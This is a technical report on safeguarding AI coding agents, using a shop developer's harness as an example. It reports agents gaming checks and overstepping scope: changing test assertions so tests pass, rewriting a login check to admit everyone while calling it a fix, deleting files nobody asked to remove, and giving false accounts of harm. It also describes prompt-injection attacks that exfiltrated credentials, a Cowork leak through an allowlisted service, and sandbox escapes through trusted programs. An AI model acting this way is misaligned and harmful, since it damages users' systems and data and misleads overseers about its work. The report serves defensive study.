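A seeded test can distinguish the two reviewers. The tester plants prompts for commands known to be harmful among the ordinary ones and counts how many the reviewer refuses. The harness must never run a planted command, even if the reviewer approves it. The random reviewer would refuse two planted prompts in a row only 0.5% of the time (0.07²), so two refusals in a row would almost rule out that reviewer. Estimating a real person's catch rate takes many more planted prompts, preferably spread over many sessions, because someone who often sees obvious traps will start looking for them.

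Anthropic ran such a test by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

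This is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 93%. Chen and Lin's low opinion of the ask list was about right for these testers, although they couldn't have established that from the number they used. At a 13.6% catch rate, an average of 1.7 of the 2 harmful commands in the example would run.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through. If people perform this poorly, asking them to confirm commands the reviewer has passed adds very little protection.

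The study has weaknesses. Anthropic published it to support making auto mode the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Mira does. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. People would probably catch even fewer harmful commands when the harm is in a script that the prompt doesn't show.

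Yan's results are a reason not to generalize the 13.6% figure to all human reviewers. In that study, people who approved each action individually blocked 5.6 percentage points more of the overreach than the automated reviewer did, based on the differences between groups. The participants saw only 18 prompts, each with a description of the action. The number and clarity of the prompts may matter as much as who reads them.

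Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the seeded test because users chose their own mode, possibly for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

### When the user carries the attack

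Human and automated reviewers often check whether a command fits what the user wants. This check fails if the user's request came from an attacker. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to send stored access credentials to an outside address. The employee used it. Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

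The 24 successes came from repeating one prompt, so they show that the success wasn't a fluke, but they don't mean that 96% of such attacks would work. According to Anthropic, the attack worked because its defences in the model use the user's intent as their reference point, and here the instruction came from the user. In the model of one decision, the harness can see only the user's messages, not the intent *i* itself, and an attacker had written those messages.

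A permission prompt would probably not have helped, because the employee already believed that the steps were part of a colleague's job. According to Anthropic, the only defence that works here is the environment the agent runs in. Limits on file access can stop the agent from reading the credentials, and limits on network traffic can block the transfer regardless of what the user has asked for.

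Auto mode has since gained "hard denies", a category of actions that the reviewer should refuse even if the user requests them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. The user's intent no longer affects the decision, which is the right change for this type of attack. But a model still has to recognise that a command falls into the category, so the rule is less reliable than blocking the network connection. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a rerun of the February prompt under the new rule.

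After the exercise, employees discussed the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat, and one of them pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Anyone who tests a harness with such material should keep it out of places that agents search.

### How automated reviewers decide and what they catch

Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about the case before deciding. In Anthropic's first published evaluation, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

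The often-quoted catch rate of 83% corresponds to that 17% miss rate. It comes from only 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 70% to 91%. The reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer also can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

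In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history, but the reviewer sometimes treated such a request as permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

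Newer tests give higher catch rates, but they measure different things.

| Reviewer | Test | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous planted commands | 13.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same planted commands | 89% |
| Claude Code auto mode, first evaluation | 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
| Claude Code auto mode, after hardening | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 93% |
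| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Because an update can introduce new failures, an assessor should repeat old tests after each one.

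Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without auto mode or other additional safeguards, so the test shows little about how much protection the reviewer adds. In the same evaluation, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer, compared with 19.03% without its restrictions.

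Trębacz and colleagues developed that reviewer, which handles requests to leave Codex's sandbox. It approves 99.1% of them, more than the 93% or 97% that humans approve, yet it refuses 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. This again shows why approval rates shouldn't be used as miss rates. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they don't expect such systems to give deterministic guarantees.

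An agent may also try again after a refusal, so a catch rate per command overstates the protection against an agent that keeps trying. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If the reviewer has an 89% chance of catching each harmful attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. For 20 attempts spread over a session, it is about 90%. These figures are pessimistic because real attempts aren't independent, and a reviewer that catches one version will often catch the next.

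Many actions never reach a reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the Codex reviewer doesn't run for routine actions that the sandbox already permits. Claude Code's reviewer also skips file reads and edits inside the project. Neither reviewer would have examined the edit that set Mira's tax rate to 0.02.

Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The seeded test suggests that few people keep that up for long, but Mira should still read the command herself for a rare change to the live shop.

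### Asking less often

Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84%, which would leave 160 of the 1,000 prompts in the example. If both harmful commands need something outside the sandbox, they are 2 of 160 prompts instead of 2 of 1,000, and Mira is more likely to be paying attention when they appear. But if one of them deletes files inside the workspace, it runs without a prompt. The remaining prompts are more worth reading only if the sandbox's limits match what Mira wants to protect.

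In an OpenAI example that combines a sandbox with an automated reviewer, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user. The user therefore had 3 decisions to make instead of 720, but we can't tell from the example how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

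For Mira, the sandbox should come first, with her credentials out of its reach and an egress allowlist limited to what her tests need. It's the only one of these measures that also works if she pastes in a harmful request. An automated reviewer can then handle requests to go beyond those limits. She can add a short denylist against common accidents, as long as she doesn't count on it to stop a determined attacker.

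The harness can also include more information in her remaining prompts. It already computes file hashes, so next to `python -m pytest` it could list every workspace file that has changed since she last approved that command. She would then know which files to open before she approves it again.

Four checks would show whether the new gate works as intended:

- Plant a prompt for a harmless command that looks dangerous, late in a long session, and record whether Mira refuses it.
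- Choose "don't ask again" for the tests, let the agent edit a test file, and request the tests again. The harness should ask again or run them only inside the sandbox.
- Request a command too long for the prompt window. Mira should be unable to approve it before she has seen all of it.
- Disconnect the automated reviewer and request a command that needs review. The harness should ask Mira or refuse, and it should never treat the missing answer as approval.

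## Harm inside permitted file operations

Mira's shop is supposed to ship orders of 50 euros or more for free, but `shipping.py` contains `if total > 50:`, so a customer with an order of exactly 50 euros still pays 4.90 for shipping. The test `assert shipping(50) == 0` therefore fails, and Mira asks the agent to make it pass. The agent should replace `>` with `>=` in `shipping.py`. Instead, it changes the assertion in `tests/test_shipping.py` to `assert shipping(50) == 4.90`.

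All four rules allow this edit. The file is inside the workspace, its hash matches the last read, the longest argument has 27 characters, and the edit runs no command. If the agent then asks to run the tests, Mira sees the same command as always, and every test passes.

This is semantic harm, which comes from what a permitted operation means or causes, not from its form. Customers keep paying the wrong charge. If somebody later corrects `shipping.py`, the test will fail, so the correction will look like the mistake.

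The same edit could also be right. If Mira had decided last week that only orders above 50 euros ship free, the old assertion would be out of date and the agent should change it. The bytes are identical in both cases, so by the identical-inputs argument her rules must either allow both edits or block both.

### Locking the tests

Mira could forbid edits to tests when the task is to repair code. One developer in Zhong and colleagues' collection made the test files read-only after agents repeatedly changed, deleted or faked them. However, a harness can replace a read-only file if it writes a temporary file and swaps it into place, because Linux then checks the folder's permissions instead of the file's. A path rule that denies edits under `tests/` avoids this problem, but an approved command can still change the files.

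It is safer to keep a second copy of the tests where the agent can't write and to run that copy against the changed code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) grades coding agents this way. It copies into a fresh container only the files the agent was allowed to change, then runs tests there that the agent never saw. Mira's protected tests would still fail for the 50-euro order, whatever the agent had done to the tests in the workspace. She would have to update the protected copy herself whenever the shop's rules change.

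Locking tests doesn't protect the code they test. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told Claude Code that a test of an admin page was failing with the message "unauthorized" and asked it to make the test pass. The agent left the test alone and rewrote the login check, which it said had refused everybody. The new check admitted everybody and contained a comment marking where a real check would go. The agent reported this as a fix. A second test, checking that the page refuses visitors who aren't logged in, would have exposed the problem.

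### How Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports

Evidence of such harm in real projects comes mainly from 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, collected by Zhong and colleagues. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. GitHub issues supplied 205 of the reports, social media 31, product forums 25, blog posts 18 and the US National Vulnerability Database 11. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37).

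Only 158 of the 290 reports are incidents with confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. Zhong and colleagues first worked through 100 reports by hand and defined the categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and they reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They do not report how often the agent's labels agreed with their own.

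The table shows what happened in the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks. Each row excludes reports where the answer is unknown, so the percentages have different denominators.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do to the files? | Overwrote or otherwise changed them 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | Outside the project 42%, only inside it 58% |
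| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing were wrong 68%, admitted the harm 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with much effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

The last two figures in the bottom row add up to the 40% that Zhong and colleagues call unrecoverable. The harm outside the project affected system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) and secrets (13%). In the remaining 58%, the agent did the damage inside the project, where a workspace rule allows it to work. One agent overwrote a file full of credentials with a single variable. Another edited a script, which then automatically deleted 50 voice samples that the user had selected over seven sessions.

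Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes in all 290 reports, and a report can have more than one. In 76 reports, the model pursued the wrong goal. Examples include three reports of changed assertions and one of an agent that deleted years of teaching material instead of archiving it. In 50, the model interpreted the task correctly but went beyond its scope. One agent was asked to delete only the files it had created and deleted all the project's code. In 27, the model used a tool incorrectly. In 38, the model ignored an instruction, and in 28, the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's working text.

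Guards are better at stopping an agent that exceeds its scope than one that pursues the wrong goal. If Mira lists the files that a task may touch, the harness can block edits to any others, but an agent with the wrong goal often edits only the listed files, which the harness allows. Written instructions are not a dependable substitute for guards. In one of the three reports about changed tests, an agent kept weakening tests despite explicit project rules.

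### What public reports cannot show

The collection contains no rates because nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble. The 97 reports about Claude Code would be about one per 10,000 sessions if they came from a million sessions, but about one per million if they came from a hundred million. For the same reason, they don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous than Copilot, which has 28 reports. Claude Code may have more users, or users who are more likely to file a public issue.

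People also report what they notice and what upsets them. Someone whose drive is wiped may post about it the same evening, but a wrong assertion can go unnoticed in a project for a year. Quiet errors like the one in Mira's shop are therefore probably underrepresented, which partly explains why 83% noticed the harm immediately. The 40% is probably too high for agents' mistakes in general, because few people complain publicly about something they reversed in a minute.

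The reports do establish that each of these failures happens outside the laboratory. How often they happen is a question for controlled tests.

### Overeager agents that break no rule

Qu and colleagues built such a test from 500 scenarios and did about 7,500 runs, using four harnesses and six models. Each scenario gives the agent a harmless request that it can complete without overstepping. They call an action overeager if the request doesn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location.

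In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. In the example runs, three of the four harnesses deleted `.env.old`, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

Fixed code scores each run by comparing hashes of all files before and after, reading a log of the agent's commands and built-in tool calls, and checking whether the agent triggered any of the scenario's traps. Before admitting a scenario, Qu and colleagues confirmed that a scripted cautious agent would trigger fewer traps than a scripted reckless one.

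None of these actions violated a permission. Qu and colleagues had switched off the harnesses' confirmation prompts and given Codex full access to the machine. Even if Mira's path rule had covered deletions, the harness would have allowed the agent to delete `.env.old`, because the file was in the folder where the agent was supposed to work. A sensible person would understand that "tidy up" did not include deleting that file, but no permission enforced that limit.

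Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios with and without a block of text in the request that states what the user consents to, and left everything else identical. Removing the block raised the share of overeager runs from 0.0% to 17.1% with Claude Code and the model GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

Stating the scope had a much weaker effect in the full set of 500 scenarios. GLM-4.6 in Claude Code overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios without a statement of scope, in 12.2% with a hint in a project file, and in 11.8% with an explicit statement. A difference of 2.6 percentage points between groups of about 167 scenarios could easily be chance. Qu and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to other features that vary in the full set, such as the wording of the request and the number of distracting files. They also say that they hand-picked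 the 76 scenarios and that the effect there is an upper bound for especially sensitive cases. A repeat with MiniMax-M2.7 and no statement gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%. Mira should still write down what the agent may touch, since it takes only one sentence, but she shouldn't rely on it to keep the agent within scope.

The choice of harness made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code and in 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The study's highest rate is therefore above the 17.1% that Rashidi gives as the upper end. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower rate in OpenHands to its practice of asking the user before it continues. They had turned off its confirmation setting as well, so the result is little evidence of what that setting would add.

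The scoring code is known to raise false alarms. Two people re-examined 50 runs and confirmed 19 of the 25 that the code had flagged. All six false alarms came from one category of scenario, and the code had missed nothing that the reviewers considered overeager. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), covers 20 combinations of harness and model in 10,000 runs. It also counts file changes that nobody requested, so it can detect harm even where no one planted a trap.

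Cheating on tests was rare in this benchmark. A repetition with 11 combinations of harness and model ran the 24 test-cheating scenarios 264 times in total, and one run was overeager. Bypassing a safety check, the category that includes the login example, occurred in 11 of 30 scenarios with Claude Code and GLM-4.6. Agents may change assertions less often than complaints suggest, or these scenarios may not have been strong enough to elicit the behavior. In either case, Mira should monitor the login code as well as her tests.

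### Working code with a security flaw

An agent can also cause harm while working toward the right goal and editing only the files it should. Suppose Mira asks for a page where customers can look up an order by its number. The agent writes a page that shows the correct order but never checks whether the order belongs to the customer asking for it. Mira's tests pass, but any customer can read other customers' addresses by entering their order numbers.

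In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents write code that is both correct and secure. They searched the history of 41 open-source C and C++ projects for the exact changes in which developers had introduced memory-safety flaws (errors in how a program uses memory). From 4,993 known flaws, they obtained 105 tasks. In each task, the agent receives the project as it was just before the change and a feature description of about 200 words that doesn't mention security.

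The evaluation first runs the project's tests to check whether the new code behaves like the original developer's version, and counts the code as incorrect if any result differs. It then runs a program that triggers the historical flaw to check whether the agent has repeated it. Finally, a scanner looks for new risks in the code. Chen and colleagues label code that it flags "suspicious" rather than "vulnerable" because scanners raise false alarms.

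The best combination, the research harness SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code in 25 of 105 tasks (23.8%). The other 76.2% include incorrect and merely suspicious solutions as well as vulnerable ones. Code that works but is vulnerable is more worrying, and *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports that over 70% of functionally correct code from agents contained exploitable flaws. It also found that current ways of prompting agents to write secure code are inadequate.

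Newer models still often write insecure code. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues reported results for six recent models on 450 tasks in seven programming languages. The models produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1%. At most about a third of its working solutions were secure (25.1 ÷ 73.6, assuming it had the lowest rate of working code). Some of the researchers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, whose own model helped write the tests and was one of the six tested. It ranked in the middle, so there is no sign that this helped it.

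The two benchmarks use different tasks and tests, so the difference between 23.8% and 25.1% doesn't measure a year's progress. Both teams also chose tasks around known flaws, and every task in *SecureVibeBench* is one that a human developer had got wrong, so neither figure applies to everyday programming or shows that agents are worse than people.

The pattern of failures is more useful to Mira than the totals. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy. Her order page has this kind of weakness because nobody wrote down that customers may see only their own orders. Letting the agent work for more rounds didn't improve security.

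### Staging, snapshots and progressive permission

If a guard can't detect a harmful edit in advance, the harness can still keep it from taking effect until someone has looked at it. Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, does this in three ways.

The first is staging. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS copies it into a separate store and changes only the copy. It keeps a map that links each path to a staged copy, to an original file, or to nothing if the agent has deleted the file. Programs that the agent starts read files through this map, so its tests run on the changed code. YoloFS records every change in a journal. The agent cannot commit its changes, which would apply them to the real files. At the end, Mira reviews the net result and either commits or discards it.

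Snapshots let the agent correct its own mistakes. After each command, YoloFS puts a marker in the journal and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. When a program next writes to a staged file, YoloFS makes a new version and keeps the old one. The agent can therefore return to the state before any given command. The abandoned changes stay in the journal, so Mira can review them and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

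Progressive permission covers accesses that can't be undone, especially reading secrets. A path can have one of five settings: allow everything, allow reading only, allow reading but ask before writing, ask every time, or deny. A file without its own setting inherits the setting of the nearest folder above it. When YoloFS asks the user, it shows the path, the operation and the program's name, and it denies access if the user doesn't answer in time. The user can turn an answer into a lasting rule, but the agent can't change the rules or answer for the user.

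In the shipping example, Mira's review would show that only `tests/test_shipping.py` had changed. The request was to repair a bug, so a change to only a test file is a reason to look closer. Staging would also have delayed the harm from the edit to `settings.ini`, because the nightly job runs outside the agent's view and would have read the original file until she committed the change.

Git would show her the changed assertion too, if she compared versions before accepting the work. But Git doesn't track files outside the project or those it is configured to ignore, which often include passwords. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

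If Mira builds staging into her own harness, the edit tool has to write through the staging area, because YoloFS's connection to Claude Code redirects commands, and an edit tool running outside the staged view would change the real files immediately. The harness should also repeat the hash check when she commits, because she may have edited the same file herself during the session, and the staged copy would overwrite her work.

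### How well YoloFS worked

With YoloFS, Claude Code corrected the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks where it was hidden, although Zhong and colleagues gave the agent no hint to look for it. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate is about 39% to 94%. The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out more than it would in a large project.

Once the agent had the list of changes, how well the damage was hidden made no visible difference. The agent corrected two of the three tasks with a single readable script, two of the three in which a build file called another script, both tasks with longer chains, and two of the three with compiled programs. In the three it missed, the damage looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original, an installer reset the settings, and a program for repairing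 configuration files overwrote them.

In the shipping example, showing the agent a list of its changes would probably not lead it to undo the changed assertion. The agent made that change on purpose, and changing an assertion looks like part of the job when the job is to make a test pass.

On the 112 routine tasks, the drop in average interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 came mostly from files inside the project, where the average fell from 0.8 to 0, compared with 1.1 to 0.9 for files outside it. The drop occurred mostly because YoloFS postpones decisions about project files until the end. Zhong and colleagues counted only interruptions that the agent needed in order to continue, so these numbers exclude the final review. Codex without YoloFS also averaged 0.4 interruptions and completed every task, but it offered no comparable way to discard the result.

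The slowdown is small. Reading and writing a large file took about as long as on an ordinary Linux file system. In a test that followed a Linux kernel developer's work, the only notable delay was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### What undo leaves to the reviewer

Staging can reverse changes to files, but not the disclosure of a secret that the agent has read. Once the harness passes a password to the model, the text has usually been sent to the model provider's servers, and discarding the session doesn't remove it from them. The rule that denies access has to exist before the agent first reads the file. Progressive permission helps only if Mira recognises from the path that the file is sensitive, and she can't tell from the name `notes.txt` that a file contains a password.

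Undo must also last longer than the session. In 10% of the reports with a known answer, the user noticed the harm only later, and by then a hurried user may already have committed the changes. So Mira needs to keep older versions somewhere the agent can't write.

Even with a complete list of changes, a reviewer needs to understand what they mean. The review shows that the expected charge went from 0 to 4.90, but only somebody who knows the shop's shipping policy can say whether that is an error. Mira knows the policy, but a colleague or an automated reviewer may not. Any reviewer could learn it from a comment beside the test, such as "orders of 50 euros or more ship free", unless the agent has changed the comment too.

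The order page is harder to review because its flaw is a missing line. In Wu and colleagues' largest tasks, the agent has to write about 4,100 lines on average, while the developers' fix for the known flaw changed an average of 31. A reviewer would have to find a gap of that size in a list of changes that otherwise looks fine.

Mira can reduce this work by turning the policies she knows into tests and keeping them in the protected copy. In a test for the order page, one customer places an order, a second customer requests it, and the test passes only if the shop refuses. She could also have the review show changes to tests, login code and settings first, since a small edit there can do more harm than a long one elsewhere.

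## Harm through permitted channels and trusted programs

Suppose Mira now runs her agent's commands in an operating-system sandbox that allows writes only to the workspace and outbound traffic only to addresses on an allowlist. Even if both limits hold, a customer list can leave the machine through an allowed address, and her editor, which runs outside the sandbox, can start a program because a workspace file names it. Testing the limits would reveal neither problem, so the assessor also has to examine where permitted traffic can end up and which programs use the agent's files.

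### How files left Claude Cowork

In May 2026, Anthropic described such a leak in Claude Cowork. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen, and a proxy checks its network traffic against an allowlist. The allowlist included Anthropic's own service, `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork can't function without it.

In a case that an outside party disclosed to the company, a file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist, so the files reached the attacker's account.

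The virtual machine connected only to listed addresses throughout, as promised, but the user also needed workspace files to reach only their own account. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a grant of capabilities, because it permits every function available at that address, which here included uploading files to any Anthropic account. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how strict a list is. A single entry for a code-hosting site may let the agent download a library, publish a file, or comment on a stranger's project.

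Anthropic's fix was a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It intercepts requests to the company's service and passes only those with the token issued to that machine for the session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make the server fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

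This check works because Anthropic controls the product, the token and the service. For another company's service, Mira would need a proxy that can decrypt the traffic and is configured to recognize how that service identifies accounts. An approved server may also pass data on. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security startup AIR found a way to leak data from Vercel Sandbox through an approved server, and that Vercel had no patch for the leak as of 13 October 2026.

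### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic account of a trusted program misusing its permissions, a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there could write optional debugging output to a file named by the user. It also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write to that directory. SYSX also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

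The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that holds authority from two sources and can't separate them. It needed its own authority to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. The code for the debugging output was correct when written and became unsafe only when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission.

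Hardy considers having the compiler check file names but finds no satisfactory rule. Users have good reasons to send output to other directories, some users may have legitimate access to SYSX, and a rule protecting only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

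His preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give. The folder handles recommended for the path guard work in much the same way.

Most programs today use ambient authority instead. They only have to name a file and an operation, and the operating system allows the operation if the user who started the program has permission. Mira's editor can therefore access nearly everything she can, no matter who supplied the file name.

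In the Cowork case, the attacker supplied a valid key for the destination, and Claude had permission to read the user's files. A valid key proves that its holder may write to an account, but not that these files may be sent there.

### Programs that trust the workspace

Editors, version control and build tools can become confused deputies when they use files that an agent wrote. An editor's project settings may name the program that runs or formats the code. Git can run scripts when a developer commits a change, and a build tool runs whatever the build file specifies. If Mira starts one of these tools outside the sandbox, the agent's file determines what code runs, and that code runs with her permissions.

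The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes routes of this general kind that the security company Pillar Security reported in July 2026. They led out of the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. The makers had fixed most of them, but Google had not patched the two in Antigravity.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. Suppose the agent adds a cleanup step to the shop's build file but names the wrong folder, so the step deletes files in `/home/mira/shop-old`. During the session, the sandbox blocks the deletion and the build continues with a warning, but the faulty step stays in the build file. When Mira runs the build in her own terminal the next day, it deletes the files.

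The next agent session also reads the workspace. Anthropic warns that injected text in an agent's memory or project instructions loads again each time the agent starts. If Mira's agent copies a sentence from a malicious web page into its own instruction file, the next session may treat that sentence as an instruction from Mira.

The agent can also leak data without network access if someone who reads its work publishes it. For example, if the agent copies customer addresses into a page of the shop, anyone can read them once Mira puts the page online.

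### What a refusal reveals

Refusals can leak information too. In Chinaei's test, the agent learned from a refusal that a protected file existed and passed that on, which Chinaei calls causality laundering. One answer may reveal little, but 20 independent yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million (2²⁰) possibilities. The agent could also disguise what it has learned by first passing it through a harmless tool such as a calculator.

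Chinaei's monitor links each refusal to the next call and blocks that call. This would often interrupt ordinary work. When Mira's harness denies an edit because the file has changed, the agent is supposed to read the file again, and the monitor would block that read. Taken literally, the published algorithm would then count the blocked read as another refusal and block the next call too. Chinaei acknowledges the method produces false alarms and suggests a configurable time window as one refinement.

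Giving the same refusal for existing and missing files, as in the path guard tests, hides whether a file exists without blocking later calls. The agent can still learn which locations are off limits.

### Why some leakage survives a practical sandbox

The general problem is older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. The customer wants to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. Lampson divides the possible routes into three classes:

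- Storage channels are places that the program can write and another program can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels have a proper purpose but can carry extra information. The program's owner must receive a copy of the bill, for example, and the program could encode data in the amount.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. A program can vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program can measure the resulting changes in speed.

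Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson considers this impractical because the ban would have to cover even ordinary requests to the operating system, which can also leak data. He argues that a trustworthy operating system could in principle block these leaks. However, its designers would first have to find every channel, and he doubts that any rigorous method could do this for even a moderately complex system.

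Closing the known channels can also reduce performance. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a system can close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson suggests that customers who can accept some leakage limit how much information a covert channel can carry, which is less demanding than closing it.

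The value of such a limit depends on the size of the secret. Suppose Mira could hold a channel to one bit per second. A customer database of 50 million characters, at eight bits each, would take more than 12 years to leak. The 40-character secret of an AWS key, at about six bits per character, would take four minutes. As with size caps, the limit does little to protect keys, so it makes more sense to keep them away from the agent.

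### Removing keys, binding accounts and locking files

Anthropic keeps the user's credentials for Cowork in the host computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine receives a token with narrower permissions for one session, and revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own credentials. An agent can't leak a key that never enters its sandbox, but it may still be able to use the key through a proxy. If Mira's proxy adds a key to the agent's requests, and that key can delete her online repository, the agent can request the deletion without seeing the key. The key's permissions therefore need to be as narrow as the task allows. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox also wouldn't have stopped the Cowork leak, because the attacker supplied the key.

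Binding destinations to an identity stops that leak, but the agent can still misuse the correct account, for instance by publishing a private file from Mira's own repository.

Making files read-only protects the programs outside the sandbox that use them. Cowork lets the user give the agent read-only access to a folder, write access, or write access without deletion. Mira could likewise make her editor settings and Git configuration read-only. But she has to know which files her tools execute, and a new editor extension may add another. Her list of files to protect can have gaps for the same reasons as a command denylist. She also can't make the shop's source code read-only, because the agent's job is to edit it.

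Under Lampson's rule, any untrusted program that a confined program calls must be confined too. Mira can apply this rule to programs that later use the agent's files by running builds and tests only in the sandbox, even when she starts them herself, and keeping editor extensions off until she has reviewed the agent's changes. Staging the changes gives her time for that review.

### Tracking where data came from

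Unlike these measures, information-flow control follows the data itself. It attaches labels to data and checks them before the data reaches a tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual labels, which are trusted or untrusted for integrity and public or secret for confidentiality. When a program combines several pieces of data, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind.

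CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies this idea to agents. Suppose Mira asks an agent to send her accountant a summary of `complaints.txt`. One model, which receives her request but not the file, writes a program that reads the complaints, has them summarised and sends the result. A second model with no access to tools writes the summary. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. An instruction in one of the complaints to send the customer list to a stranger may distort the summary, but it can't add another sending step to the program.

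This separation protects the choice of actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, explains that the interpreter also protects the data by recording where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these labels with a policy. Such a policy could have blocked the Cowork upload if it had recorded whose account the key belonged to, but one that recorded only the domain would have allowed the upload, as the proxy did.

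#### What CaMeL costs

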